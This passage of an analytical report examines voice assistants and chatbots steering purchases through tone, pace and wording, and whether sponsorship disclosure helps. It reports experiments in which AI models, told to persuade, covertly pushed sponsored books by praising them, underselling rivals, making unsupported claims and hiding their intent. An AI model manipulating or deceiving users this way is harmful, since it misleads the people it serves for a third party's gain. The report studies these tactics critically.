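Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a much larger effect in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*. Their 36 Chinese participants, whose average age was 22.6, used a website that imitated voice shopping and question answering. A female Mandarin voice spoke in a neutral tone or in one of five others: authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent or uncertain. Each of the five had a normal and an exaggerated version. The authoritative voice was slower and lower than the neutral one. Its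 exaggerated version had an average pitch of 222 hertz, compared with 248 hertz for the neutral voice.

When the neutral voice presented a particular product, 2.9% of choices went to it, compared with 35.3% for the authoritative voice and 61.7% for the exaggerated version. The researchers report the increase from 2.9% to 61.7% as 2,027.6%. The arithmetic is correct ((61.7 − 2.9) ÷ 2.9 is about 20.28), but dividing by such a small number makes the result very unstable. A rate of 2.9% is about one choice in 34. If one more person had chosen the product after hearing the neutral voice, the starting rate would have been 5.9% and the increase about 950%. The difference in percentage points would have fallen only slightly, from 58.8 to about 56.

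Percentage increases also make tasks hard to compare. In the question-answering task, the authoritative voice raised the selection of a false answer from 22.7% to 77.3%. That is a rise of 54.6 percentage points, close to the 58.8 in the shop, but a percentage increase of only 240.5%. Comparing the percentage increases would make the voice seem eight times more effective in the shop.

A rise of 58.8 points is still very large, and chance is very unlikely to explain it, but the wording might explain part of it. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the text slightly to suit each voice, and a sentence written for an authoritative voice may also be more convincing on paper. The starting rate was also unusually low, which left a lot of room for an increase. The participants were young and recruited through personal contacts, so older shoppers might respond quite differently.

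Several tones backfired. For some tasks, participants answered on a seven-point scale, where a higher score meant that the voice was closer to having its intended effect. An urgent voice raised the intention to buy from 3.50 to 3.74, but an exaggerated version lowered it to 3.24. One participant said that the urgency was motivating at first but then produced resistance. An emotional voice raised the intention to buy from 3.12 to 3.76, but most of that gain disappeared when the researchers exaggerated the tone. A hesitant voice, which the researchers hoped would discourage returns and bad reviews, lowered the score from 3.23 to 2.88.

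Friendly and urgent voices did worst when the agent stated supposed facts. A friendly voice reduced trust in a false claim from 4.91 to 4.42, and an urgent voice reduced it from 4.78 to 3.85. One participant thought the friendly voice was too casual for the subject. In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 36 said they strongly disliked voices that conveyed false urgency. It seems that tone has to suit the task, and that a voice that sounds like a salesperson loses credibility when it answers medical questions.

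Researchers have also tested tone on real customers. In *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran five randomised field experiments in which chatbots made 123,946 sales calls. Gentle and stern voices both did better than coquettish ones. The stern voice's success fits the idea that sounding authoritative can help sell, but the researchers found no tone or other kind of voice that was best for everyone.

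### Naturalness and pace

Older synthetic voices join short pieces of recorded speech, while newer ones come from a neural network and sound more like a person. In *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making*, Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva (2024) tested whether this difference affects which meals people choose. They first played three male voices to 50 people, who found the two neural voices easier to understand and more enjoyable than the older one. Another 101 people then heard four pairs of meals, such as grilled chicken with quinoa or grilled cod with wild rice, and chose the more appealing meal in each pair. For 73 of them, the older voice read one meal and a neural voice read the other. For the other 28, the older voice read both.

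The 73 people tended to favour the meals that the neural voices read out. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), was 0.27, an effect researchers usually call small to medium.

The statistical evidence for this result is weaker than it appears. The researchers report a p-value of 0.033, meaning that a pattern at least this lopsided would occur about 3% of the time if the voice made no difference. But they give a sample size of 146 for this test, exactly twice the 73 participants. They seem to have counted each person's choices twice, once as votes for the neural voices and once as votes against the older one. If so, the second count adds no information, and counting each person once would raise the p-value to about 0.07, while Cramér's V would still be 0.27. The preference may well be real, but a sample of 73 people is too small to establish it.

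Besides sounding less natural, the older voice spoke more slowly, at about 100 words a minute compared with 150 and 180 for the neural voices, and its pitch varied much less. Dubiel and colleagues cite research suggesting that people remember speech best at around 180 words a minute. Listeners may have preferred the neural voices' meals because the older voice was slow and monotonous, and a faster, livelier version of it might have done just as well.

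More natural voices do not always inspire more trust. In a 2022 experiment by Do and colleagues, people trusted a virtual character more when it had the older kind of synthetic voice than when it had a neural one.

Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation*, tested the effect of pace alone by changing the speed of a single word. They asked people in the United Kingdom to imagine using a voice-based fitness app that asked for permission to collect their data. The request ended with "Please choose Decline or Accept". Some people heard "Decline" spoken 20% faster than normal, others heard "Accept" spoken 20% faster, and a control group heard both at normal speed. The researchers expected people to notice the faster word less and so choose the other one more often.

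They also varied the data the app requested and how the data would be handled. The mildest request was for the user's fitness goals and gender, which the app would delete after the conversation. The most intrusive was for the user's medical history, which the company could share worldwide and keep for ten years. The table shows the percentage of the 594 participants who accepted in each condition.

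| How intrusive the request was | Both words at normal speed | "Decline" faster | "Accept" faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 87.3% | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Medium | 39.7% | 44.3% | 55.8% |
| High | 25.0% | 31.8% | 23.3% |

None of the planned comparisons, one for each level of intrusiveness, found a significant difference. The largest gap, 16 points for the medium request, was also in the wrong direction, because speeding up "Accept" should have made people accept less often. The researchers then combined both hurried versions and found that people who heard either one accepted slightly more often than the control group (p = 0.047).

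Leschanowsky and colleagues suggest that uneven speech may interrupt people's thinking and make them accept out of habit. That is possible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and one barely significant finding after three nonsignificant ones is weak evidence. Participants also answered by pressing a button rather than speaking, which may have reduced the effect of how the words sounded.

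What the app asked for affected acceptance much more than how fast the voice spoke. In the control group, acceptance fell by 62 points between the mildest request and the most intrusive. The hurried versions changed acceptance by about 6 points on average across the three levels of intrusiveness.

### Age and gender

In the product review study, Pias and colleagues found that the effects of a voice's age and gender on persuasiveness depended on each other. In their model, the middle-aged male voice scored 0.60 higher than the young male voice, and the young female voice scored 0.55 higher. The middle-aged female voice scored 0.15 lower than the young male voice, because the model includes an adjustment of −1.30 for the combination of middle age and female gender.

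People found the middle-aged female voice less persuasive than either the middle-aged male or the young female one. No other differences between pairs of voices were statistically significant. Listeners' comments followed familiar stereotypes, with the middle-aged men thought to sound knowledgeable and the young women soothing. The experiment had no elderly voices because people in the pilot studies could not tell how old those voices were meant to be.

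These differences had little effect on purchases. The most and least persuasive voices were 0.75 points apart, which, multiplied by the 0.21 from the mediation analysis, gives a difference of 0.16 in the purchase score. The direct effects of age and gender on purchases were close to zero and not significant. As with tone, a weakness of the 0.21 is that people rated the voice after making their decisions.

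In *The Sound of Persuasion*, researchers at Brigham Young University describe a much larger test of gender. AI agents talked to 4,300 people by phone and tried to change their views on a political topic. The agents all had the same instructions, but some had a male voice and some a female one. Overall, the two were equally persuasive. However, the female voices did worse when they argued for positions that clash with stereotypes about women's politics, while the male voices showed no such drop.

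Earlier research consistently found gender gaps in political persuasion, but the effect of voice is hard to isolate with human speakers because men and women differ in how they argue as well as in how they sound. The study gave both voices the same instructions, which largely removes the difference in argument. It found no overall gap, which suggests that a female voice is not a general handicap. The result may not carry over to shopping, since people may hold political opinions more firmly than preferences between two brands of dishwasher tablets.

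The sales calls support the same conclusion. Jia and colleagues found that the apparent age of the voice made no overall difference, and that its gender mattered only in combination with its tone. These findings are stronger evidence than the differences in the product review study, because they come from real customers and far more of them, while the review study had 335 people imagine they were shopping. A maker that chose a middle-aged male voice because of that study would probably not get the advantage it expected.

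### Speech compared with text

In the shipping experiment by Park and colleagues, more than twice as many people paid for faster delivery by voice as by typed chat, which suggests that speech can matter even when nobody adjusts the tone. But speech does not always make people more compliant. Leschanowsky and colleagues had 343 people either read or listen to a permission request from an imaginary app and say how likely they were to accept it. Listeners were less willing than readers to accept requests of medium intrusiveness, but the researchers found no reliable difference for the mildest and most intrusive requests.

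Listeners found the requests no more intrusive than readers did, and about as clear and easy to understand. The researchers suspect people were unused to spoken requests or felt less in control of them. Some listeners asked for a written version, and one said an AI voice "did not fill me with confidence at all".

The two experiments may have had different results because people had different options when they were unsure. In the shipping experiment, they had to choose one of two delivery speeds, and the faster one sounded better. With a permission request, they could say no. If this explanation is right, speech will help a seller most when every option is a purchase, and least when refusing is easy. No one has tested this directly, and the two experiments differed in many other ways.

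Some differences between speech and text may depend on how well the agent speaks. In *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2025), 212 people interacted with an agent that recommended a camera. One version of its voice matched its prosody to what the user already knew, as people naturally do when they stress new information. For example, if a customer had already asked for a light camera, a good salesperson would stress the weight in grams, not the word "light".

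People who heard the matched voice had a more favourable attitude to the brand than people who read the agent's recommendations as text. The researchers attribute this to the voice seeming more human and the advice more personal. The comparison does not show how much the prosody contributed, because one group got both speech and matched prosody while the other got neither. The researchers also measured what people thought of the brand, not whether they bought the camera, and the flight-booking experiment shows that opinions and choices can differ widely.

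Older findings are just as mixed. According to Leschanowsky and colleagues, Rzepka and colleagues found in 2022 that searching for information by voice took less effort and was more enjoyable than searching by text. The same year, Ischen and colleagues found that voice demanded more mental effort in customer service, which made people think more critically and weakened persuasion.

### What listeners notice

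People can hear that a voice is warm or authoritative without realising that it is affecting their choice. At the end of the Mandarin study, participants identified the tone of voice correctly 76.1% of the time, although they often mistook the authoritative tone for something else. In a preliminary test, 24 other people correctly told the normal version of a tone from the exaggerated one only 55.7% of the time, when guessing would have been right about half the time.

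When Zhang and colleagues showed the 36 participants recordings of their sessions, 22 stressed the voice's importance in getting them to buy quickly, and one said that "Tone dominates over content". Yet none seems to have suspected anything. Those who noticed the voice changing took it as a normal feature of voice shopping or news reading. Many people similarly hear background music in a shop but rarely think of it as a sales technique.

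When Dubiel and colleagues asked the people choosing meals how much each of seven factors had influenced their choices, the way the assistant presented the meals came last, with an average of 2.95 out of 5. It was rated clearly below the ingredients, but not significantly below health, novelty or the combination of ingredients. People who had heard two different voices rated presentation as more important than did people who had heard only one, so they had noticed the difference to some extent.

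When people rate a voice as having little influence on their choice, they may often be right. If the effect is small, most people would have picked the same meal whichever voice read it. The few whose choice did change cannot tell from their own experience, because they cannot observe what they would otherwise have picked.

In the permission experiment, people rated the importance of the two words' speed at 3.16 out of 7 on average. Those who had heard a hurried word rated speed no more important than those who had not, and they were no less satisfied with their decision. This is not good evidence that the hurried word influenced people without their knowledge, because it may not have influenced them at all.

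Listeners sometimes become suspicious when a voice sounds exaggerated, as the comments about enthusiastic and urgent voices show. This gives companies a reason to avoid the most blatant tones, but it does little to protect listeners from mild ones. A cook who notices that the assistant sounds authoritative, but assumes it always talks that way, has no particular reason to double-check its advice.

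### How large and how general the effect is

Changing only the voice probably shifts choices by a few percentage points at most in the usual case, and the direction depends on who is listening and what the voice is selling. The 58.8 points from the Mandarin study are a poor guide to the typical effect because they come from 36 people and from the most successful of many combinations of tone and task. The best result in a small experiment with many comparisons tends to be too large, because a combination helped by chance is more likely to rank first. The permission experiment had more than sixteen times as many people, and its effect was about 6 points, if there was one at all.

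The sales calls are the best evidence of how general any effect is. If each of the five experiments had about 25,000 calls, split equally between two voices, and one customer in ten said yes, each experiment would usually detect a difference of about one percentage point. The actual call numbers and success rates may have been different, but if an older- or younger-sounding voice had changed the success rate by anywhere near 50 percentage points, Jia and colleagues would have detected it.

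An average effect of zero can hide real effects that cancel out. A voice that gained three points with men and lost three with women would make no difference overall, but a company that knew its customers' gender could use the voice only on men. Jia and colleagues found that results varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product, the type of city and whether the call took place on a weekday or at the weekend. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since dividing customers in enough ways will always produce a few. If others hold up, matching the voice to the customer would be more effective than using any single voice for everyone.

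A small effect can also add up over many orders. If a different voice persuaded one more cook in every hundred to buy brand A instead of brand B, the assistant's maker would earn an extra £13,500 in commission over a million orders, and the change would cost the cooks £30,000. The maker would not need to understand why the voice worked. It could try several voices on its customers, as it did with the two scripts, and keep the one that earned the most.

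## How far can a conversation steer a purchase, and does disclosure help?

Changing a voice but not its words usually shifts only a few choices in a hundred. Changing the words can shift many more, at least in typed chat, where researchers have run most of the experiments. The cook's speaker could praise brand A, mention a drawback of brand B and leave out the £1.80. Or it could disclose the commission. Disclosure means telling the user a fact that bears on the influence, such as that a product is sponsored.

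### Secretly sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page, while others typed to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software treated a random fifth of the titles as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored title about 20% of the time.

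One of the five groups used a search page that put sponsored titles at the top of the results. The other four used chatbots. The first chatbot placed sponsored titles first in a row of suggestions but described every book neutrally. The second had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored titles. The third had the same instructions, but the researchers warned people that it would promote some books and put a "Sponsored" label beside each of them. The fourth had instructions to persuade people subtly and hide that it was doing so.

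| Group | Chose a sponsored title | Reported any bias | Kept the book | Kept it after learning of the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat, placement only | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Chat, persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Chat, hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

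Chat by itself made little difference. In the shipping experiment, typed chat had no real advantage over a webpage. In the experiment that compared search with neutral chat, the gap was 4.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Instructing the models to persuade added another 34.4 points. All five models had similar effects, so the result does not depend on one company's product.

Placement would probably matter more in speech. These chatbot users could see several book covers side by side, and the first had only a small advantage. In Mari and colleagues' experiment, half of the people who bought batteries by voice took the first product they heard.

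Few people noticed the steering. When the researchers asked afterwards, 22.3% of the persuasion group said they had perceived any bias, and most of those could name the promoted titles. In the hidden persuasion group, only 14.6% reported bias, which is not reliably more than in the two groups where nobody had tried to persuade them. Hiding the intent cut the share of sponsored choices by about 20 points, but hidden persuasion still led more people to choose sponsored titles than placement did.

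### Praise for one book, faint praise for the rest

Salvi and colleagues sorted the models' techniques into eleven types and compared how often each appeared in descriptions of sponsored and other titles. In the persuasion group, the models used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored titles than for others. They also tied sponsored books to the reader's tastes 65 points more often and made flattering claims that the catalogue could not support 43 points more often. Claims that contradicted the catalogue were rare, with a difference of 3 points.

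The models also described unsponsored books less favorably. They attached caveats or warnings to these books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

This underselling seems to explain much of the models' influence on what people chose. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the models added many caveats to competing books or described them flatly. Tailoring the pitch to the reader had the third-strongest link to that choice. Praise showed no clear relationship with it, but the models praised nearly every sponsored book, so there were few conversations without praise to compare. These are correlations, and because the models adapted to each reader, someone who already liked the sponsored book may have prompted the model to say more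 about it.

When the models had to hide their intent, they still used most of the caveats (a difference of 38 points) but almost stopped giving rivals flat descriptions (8 points). They also tailored the pitch about half as much. Presumably, a long paragraph about one book beside a single line about another looks suspicious on a screen.

A listener cannot see that imbalance. If the speaker tells the cook that brand B is cheaper "but some people find it leaves marks", the cook has no star rating in view to check the remark against. The speaker can also leave out brand B, which is normal for a voice assistant. Underselling should therefore be easier in speech than in typed chat, though nobody appears to have repeated the book experiment using speech.

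### Who kept the book

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. The researchers then revealed which titles were sponsored and let everyone choose again. In the persuasion group, 26 people who had kept their book now took the dollar, and five switched the other way, so the share keeping it fell from 37.6% to 32.4%. Salvi and colleagues infer that the models had created genuine conviction, because people the chatbot had persuaded stood by their choices about as often as everyone else.

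The fall of 5 points looks small because it is measured across everyone in the group, including the majority who had already taken the dollar. About 152 of the 404 people had kept their book, and 26 of them (17%) then gave it up. In the search group the figure was about 8%. Some of the 152 had chosen titles that weren't sponsored, so they had less reason to change their minds. If sponsored titles were as common among the kept books as in the whole group, about 93 people had kept one. If all 26 switchers were among those 93, 28% of the people with a sponsored book gave it up once they knew.

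The $1 offer is also a weak test of how much participants wanted the books they had picked. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet nearly two-thirds of participants preferred the $1. Most people in every group evidently did not care much about their book, which makes them easy to steer to a different one.

The result is reassuring about harm only when the sponsored product is about as good as the alternatives. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it received the five closest matches to the request, and the software randomly marked one as sponsored. A sponsored book was therefore as good a match, on average, as the other four, and a reader who took it lost little. The cook who takes brand A, by contrast, pays £3 more for slightly worse tablets. The experiment cannot show how many people the models would have steered to a worse product, or how many of them would have kept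 it.

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harm in the outcome from harm in the process. Here the outcome was mostly harmless, but the process included unsupported claims and one-sided warnings, which even readers who liked the book had heard. Some people gave up their book after learning of the sponsorship, though the book itself had not changed. Some may have resented the steering, while others may sensibly have concluded that a book which needed so much promotion was less good than it sounded. Either way, they would have wanted to know about the sponsorship earlier.

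### Expert persuaders and eight weeks of hints

Two other large experiments in 2026 seem to point in opposite directions about how persuasive AI is. Both were mainly about political opinions.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and human experts argue for policies in typed conversations. The experts included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters shifted people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more. In another test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and an AI model by 21.3 pence.

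The AI systems were more persuasive than the debaters because they said more. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

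That suggests a voice agent would lose some of the advantage. At 150 words a minute, a 294-word message takes almost two minutes to say, which is too long for an answer about dishwasher tablets. But a voice agent would still be faster than the restricted version of the AI, which took about 92 seconds to deliver some 55 words. A voice agent could say them in 22 seconds. Its advantage over a human salesperson on the phone, who talks at much the same speed, is harder to predict, because Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text.

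Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, there was no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. This fading matters a great deal for an election campaign but much less for a shop, because a customer only has to stay convinced until they agree to buy.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in everyday use. They gave 3,160 registered voters in three American states a general-purpose chatbot with typed and hands-free voice modes. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The reported effects combine the two modes.

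Opinions in one group moved by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single, openly persuasive chat moved opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, those effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points of support, and the 1-point effect is too small to distinguish from zero.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. When it did come up, the chatbot typically used 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Another reason is that a passing remark is weak persuasion even when people hear it, as the estimated effect on those who received the argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations.

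Shopping removes the first obstacle, because someone who asks for dishwasher tablets has already raised the subject. A smaller test in the same project is a better comparison because its participants were also talking about the relevant subject. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present either a favourable view or a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations more than the balanced one, about five times the main experiment's effect, and much of that difference remained three weeks later. The slant was hidden, as in the main experiment.

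People who received the covert arguments were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. This would give a company some reason not to slip opinions into unrelated conversations, but less reason to hold back in a shop, where customers expect the assistant to name products.

### What the Fire TV figure compares

Amazon says customers who ask Fire TV for something to watch now pick Alexa's top recommendation "over 40% more" than they did with the original Alexa. This seems to show that people are becoming more willing to follow an assistant's advice. They ask by voice, but the television can show the suggestions on screen.

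The figure is a relative increase, not the share of people who take the top recommendation. Rijo (2026) points out in *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+* that Amazon gave no starting rate, period or method. An increase of 40% could take the rate from 10% to 14%, or from 50% to 70%.

The figure may not even describe a rate. Amazon also says that customers have nearly twice as many conversations with Alexa+ on Fire TV as they had with the old version. If "40% more" counts the number of picks, and searches doubled along with conversations, the share of searches in which people took the top recommendation fell by 30% (1.4 ÷ 2 = 0.7). Rijo takes the figure to mean that people pick the top result more often per search, which is the more natural reading. Even so, it is almost no evidence about steering, because better recommendations would produce the same increase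 and choosing a film is not the same as buying something.

### Why the labels did so little

In the book experiment, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored title despite a warning and labels that were as prominent as most advertising labels. That is 5.7 points lower than without them, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the plausible range runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. Even the largest fall in that range would leave sponsored choices at 46%, well above the 26.8% in the neutral chat. The comparison is also less reliable than the others because Salvi and colleagues ran the labelled version about three weeks after the unlabelled one, with new participants.

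Only 39.9% of the labelled group reported any bias, although all of them had received the warning. Some may have ignored the labels, and others may have seen them but felt that open promotion did not count as bias.

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem among 179 people who used a typed chatbot. Some versions of the chatbot worked adverts into their answers. About 49% of those who had an advertising notice on the screen spotted no adverts. People rated answers with unlabelled adverts as more credible and helpful than answers with none. With the notice, they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. Labels can therefore damage people's opinion of a chatbot without necessarily changing what they buy, and that damage gives a company a reason to make the labels faint.

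Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, offer a way to see what a label misses. They define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

influence = P(product, with the intervention) − P(product, without it)

Each P is the probability that the system recommends the product, or that the user chooses it, given what the user wants and the situation. In the book experiment, the instruction to persuade had an influence of 61.2% − 26.8% = 34.4 percentage points, if neutral chat with the same placement is the baseline. Qiu and Mei argue that people should be able to identify such an intervention, estimate its effect and contest it.

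A "Sponsored" label helps with the first of these, but only for the product that carries it. The models did much of their steering in what they wrote about the other books, which had no label. In the tablet example, the cook would not know from the word "sponsored" beside brand A that the remark about marks left by brand B was also part of the sales pitch. Salvi and colleagues found that the labels did not make the models steer any less. Some models even presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

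A maker could prevent that last trick by using a fixed notice instead of letting the model compose one. The notice would also be more useful if it described the conflict of interest: "Brand A pays us more than brand B, which costs £3 less." This takes about five seconds to say and states the comparison outright, which helped Munz's listeners. Nobody seems to have tested whether mentioning the commission would also make listeners sceptical of the advice.

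### Notices for the ear

A spoken notice lasts only a second or two, so a listener who is busy cooking may miss it, whereas a label stays on the screen. But a spoken notice can't be tucked into a corner the way a label can. Someone listening to a recommendation will usually hear the words just before it, so a notice placed there could be easier to catch than the one that half of Tang and colleagues' participants missed. No published experiment appears to have compared the purchases of shoppers who heard a spoken sponsorship notice with those of shoppers who heard none.

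The agent should probably say "This is an advert" before it recommends a product, so that the listener can judge each claim as it arrives. If the notice comes after the recommendation, the cook has already formed an impression of brand A, and if it comes after "Shall I order it?", the cook may have said yes. If it comes only at the start of a long conversation, the cook may have forgotten it by the time the agent names a product. Repeating a short notice before each sponsored product would avoid both problems, though it would cause some irritation.

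Podcasts offer the nearest practical experience with spoken disclosure. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the UK's advertising regulator, has guidance for adverts that presenters read aloud. The ASA's *New guidance on making ads clear in podcasts* (2024) describes research in which listeners recognised adverts more easily when a spoken label was not too long and came with music or a sound effect. The ASA's *Disclosure of host read ads in podcasts* recommends using the same sound at the beginning and end of each advertising break. The sound should accompany a clear spoken term at the start, because a new listener would not know what a jingle alone means.

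A different speaker can help too. ASA's *Be Still My Sponsored Heart* notes that listeners can generally recognise an advert when somebody other than the presenter reads it. An assistant could likewise use a separate voice for adverts. *Should Siri be a Source or Medium for Ads?* (2022) names the two options in its title. An assistant that recommends brand A in its usual voice is the source of the advert, which then benefits from whatever trust the user has in the assistant. If another voice reads the advert, the assistant is more like a medium, such as a radio playing a commercial.

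Advertisers might not lose much from such a rule. Park, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Alexa, Tell Me More! The Effectiveness of Advertisements through Smart Speakers*, found that varying the talker did not affect how well people recognised the advertised brand and product. They did not test whether a change of talker helps people realise they are hearing an advert, which is what matters for disclosure.

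A separate voice for adverts may not be enough. In the Mandarin experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people who noticed the voice changing took it for a normal feature of the service. Companies would therefore need to explain the advertising voice and use the same one every time. A company could also choose the voice that sells best, so that the voice meant to warn listeners would help persuade them. A separate voice also works only if the advert is kept apart from the rest of what the assistant says. If the assistant reads an advert for brand A in the second voice and then criticises brand B in its own, the listener will take the criticism as impartial advice.

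Sellers have a reason to blur that boundary. Park, Park and colleagues also found that people recognised the brand and product better when they could interact with an advert. Amazon Ads' *Four takeaways on how and why brands thrive with new audio technology* reports that audio adverts are more effective when they invite the listener to say something to Alexa. Once the listener replies, the advert becomes a conversation, and it is no longer obvious where the advert ends.

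The remaining option is for the assistant to answer honestly when someone asks. Several of Tang and colleagues' participants ignored the notice on the screen and asked the chatbot about its adverts instead. This suits speech well, because asking "Are you paid to say that?" is quicker than finding a settings page. The answer could also include details that nobody would want to hear with every recommendation, such as the size of the commission and which products the agent left out. But this helps only people who already suspect something. In the hidden persuasion group, 85% reported no bias even when asked directly in a questionnaire, so few of them would have thought to question the chatbot. The model would also have to answer truthfully, and the one that group used had instructions to conceal what it was doing.

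All these notices concern sponsorship. Telling people that the speaker is a machine is a different disclosure, and it would not reveal a commission.

### What the companies promise

Qiu and Mei compared the advertising policies that the main AI companies had published by May 2026. The table summarises four of those policies and adds Amazon, whose sponsored products in Alexa+ came up earlier.

| Product | Paid promotion | Where it appears |
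|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Adverts for eligible users of the free and Go plans | Below the answer, with a label |
| Microsoft's Copilot | Adverts chosen using the whole conversation | Below the answer, with an introduction |
| Google's AI Overviews | Search and shopping adverts | Above, below or, in some markets, within the overview |
| Anthropic's Claude | None | Nowhere |
| Amazon's Alexa+ | Sponsored products in some conversations | In audio as well as on screen |

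OpenAI also says that adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Anthropic rules out sponsored links, answers shaped by advertisers and product placements that the user did not ask for. Google's entry covers only the summaries shown with its search results, and Qiu and Mei found no official documentation of paid adverts inside the Gemini app.

A promise that adverts do not influence answers matters more than a promise to label them. In the book experiment, paid placement with neutral descriptions raised sponsored choices only modestly, and the large increase came when the researchers told the models to persuade. A company that keeps its answers free of advertisers' influence rules out this more powerful method. Customers cannot easily check that it does, because a slightly unenthusiastic description of a rival product looks the same whether or not anyone paid for it.

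Microsoft's policy falls in between. Copilot introduces an advert by explaining how it relates to the conversation. Microsoft calls this an "ad voice", though it need not sound different. The explanation usefully tells people why they are seeing the advert, but it also connects the product to what they have just said. In the book experiment, that kind of tailoring was associated with more sponsored choices. Whether the explanation informs people or persuades them presumably depends on how Microsoft words it.

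Most of these policies describe a page, and "below the answer" has no direct equivalent on a speaker without a screen. S. Shyam Sundar co-authored a Penn State experiment that used a web survey to present 405 people with scenarios for tailoring what voice assistants deliver. He thinks companies cannot slip adverts into speech as they do into search results, and will need users' consent. Amazon has gone ahead with sponsored products in audio, where only time and sound can separate an advert from the answer. It could have Alexa finish telling the cook about brand B, then play a short tone and say "advert" before naming brand A.

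## May a designer choose a voice because it persuades?

Suppose the speaker tells the cook, "Brand A costs £12 and has good reviews. Brand B costs £9 and has good reviews." It reads the first sentence in a warm, steady voice and the second in a flat, hurried one, because its maker has found that this sells more of brand A. Both sentences are true, and the speaker hasn't left out a product or a price, so any objection has to be about the voice.

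The accounts of manipulation differ on this case. On Klenk's account it is manipulative, because the maker picked the warm voice to increase sales and not to show the cook any reason. Susser and colleagues would ask whether the cook could easily work out how the voice was influencing them. A drop in warmth between two sentences is harder to notice and discount than constant cheerfulness. Noggle's test is whether the voice gives the cook a false belief or an unfitting feeling, such as the impression that brand B is second-rate. Sunstein's definition is the most lenient here, since the cook has heard both prices and can think about them.

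### Objections to a persuasive tone

A warm tone is no reason to buy anything, but other parts of prosody carry information. Stress shows a listener which fact is new, and hesitation suggests that the speaker is unsure. Pias and colleagues cite earlier research in which an urgent tone increased people's trust in a voice agent during emergencies. Human tone is informative partly because people cannot fully control it. A synthetic voice hesitates only when its software makes it hesitate, so its pauses are informative only if the designer has linked them to real uncertainty.

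Still, a design choice can give a person no reason to buy something without interfering with how they weigh the reasons they have. A legible typeface on the box gives the cook no reason to buy the tablets, and nobody objects to it.

People also tend not to notice how a tone affects them. Participants in the Mandarin experiment, for example, do not seem to have suspected anything. Many unnoticed influences are harmless, such as good lighting in a library, but the lack of awareness matters more when people would have been on their guard had they understood the situation. Michael Twidale, a researcher quoted by Communications of the ACM, says that people expect a sales pitch on a commercial site but may not be on their guard elsewhere. A warm sales voice is therefore easier to defend in a shopping app than on a kitchen speaker that someone has just asked how long to boil an egg.

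The more serious objection is that a voice can suggest expertise or care that the system does not have. One of Pias and colleagues' listeners said of a middle-aged male voice, "It sounded like he had been doing this for a while." The researchers had made the voice with Microsoft's speech software, so there was no experience behind it. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a participant said an emotional voice made it seem that the speaker "genuinely cared about my understanding", although the voice was presenting false claims. Two remarks do not establish how common such impressions are, and the first listener may only have been describing a sound. But they show that a voice can create these impressions without the designer adding a false statement to the script.

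### Arguments in its defence

Designers can rightly reply that they have to choose some tone, because every voice has one. Choosing a neutral voice does not solve the problem. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants trusted neutral voices more because friendly ones sounded like sales pitches, so a maker that uses a neutral voice to read out a paid recommendation may make it seem impartial when it is not. But having to choose a voice does not justify every reason for choosing it. A shopkeeper also has to put something at eye level, and can still choose between what customers need and what a supplier has paid to have there.

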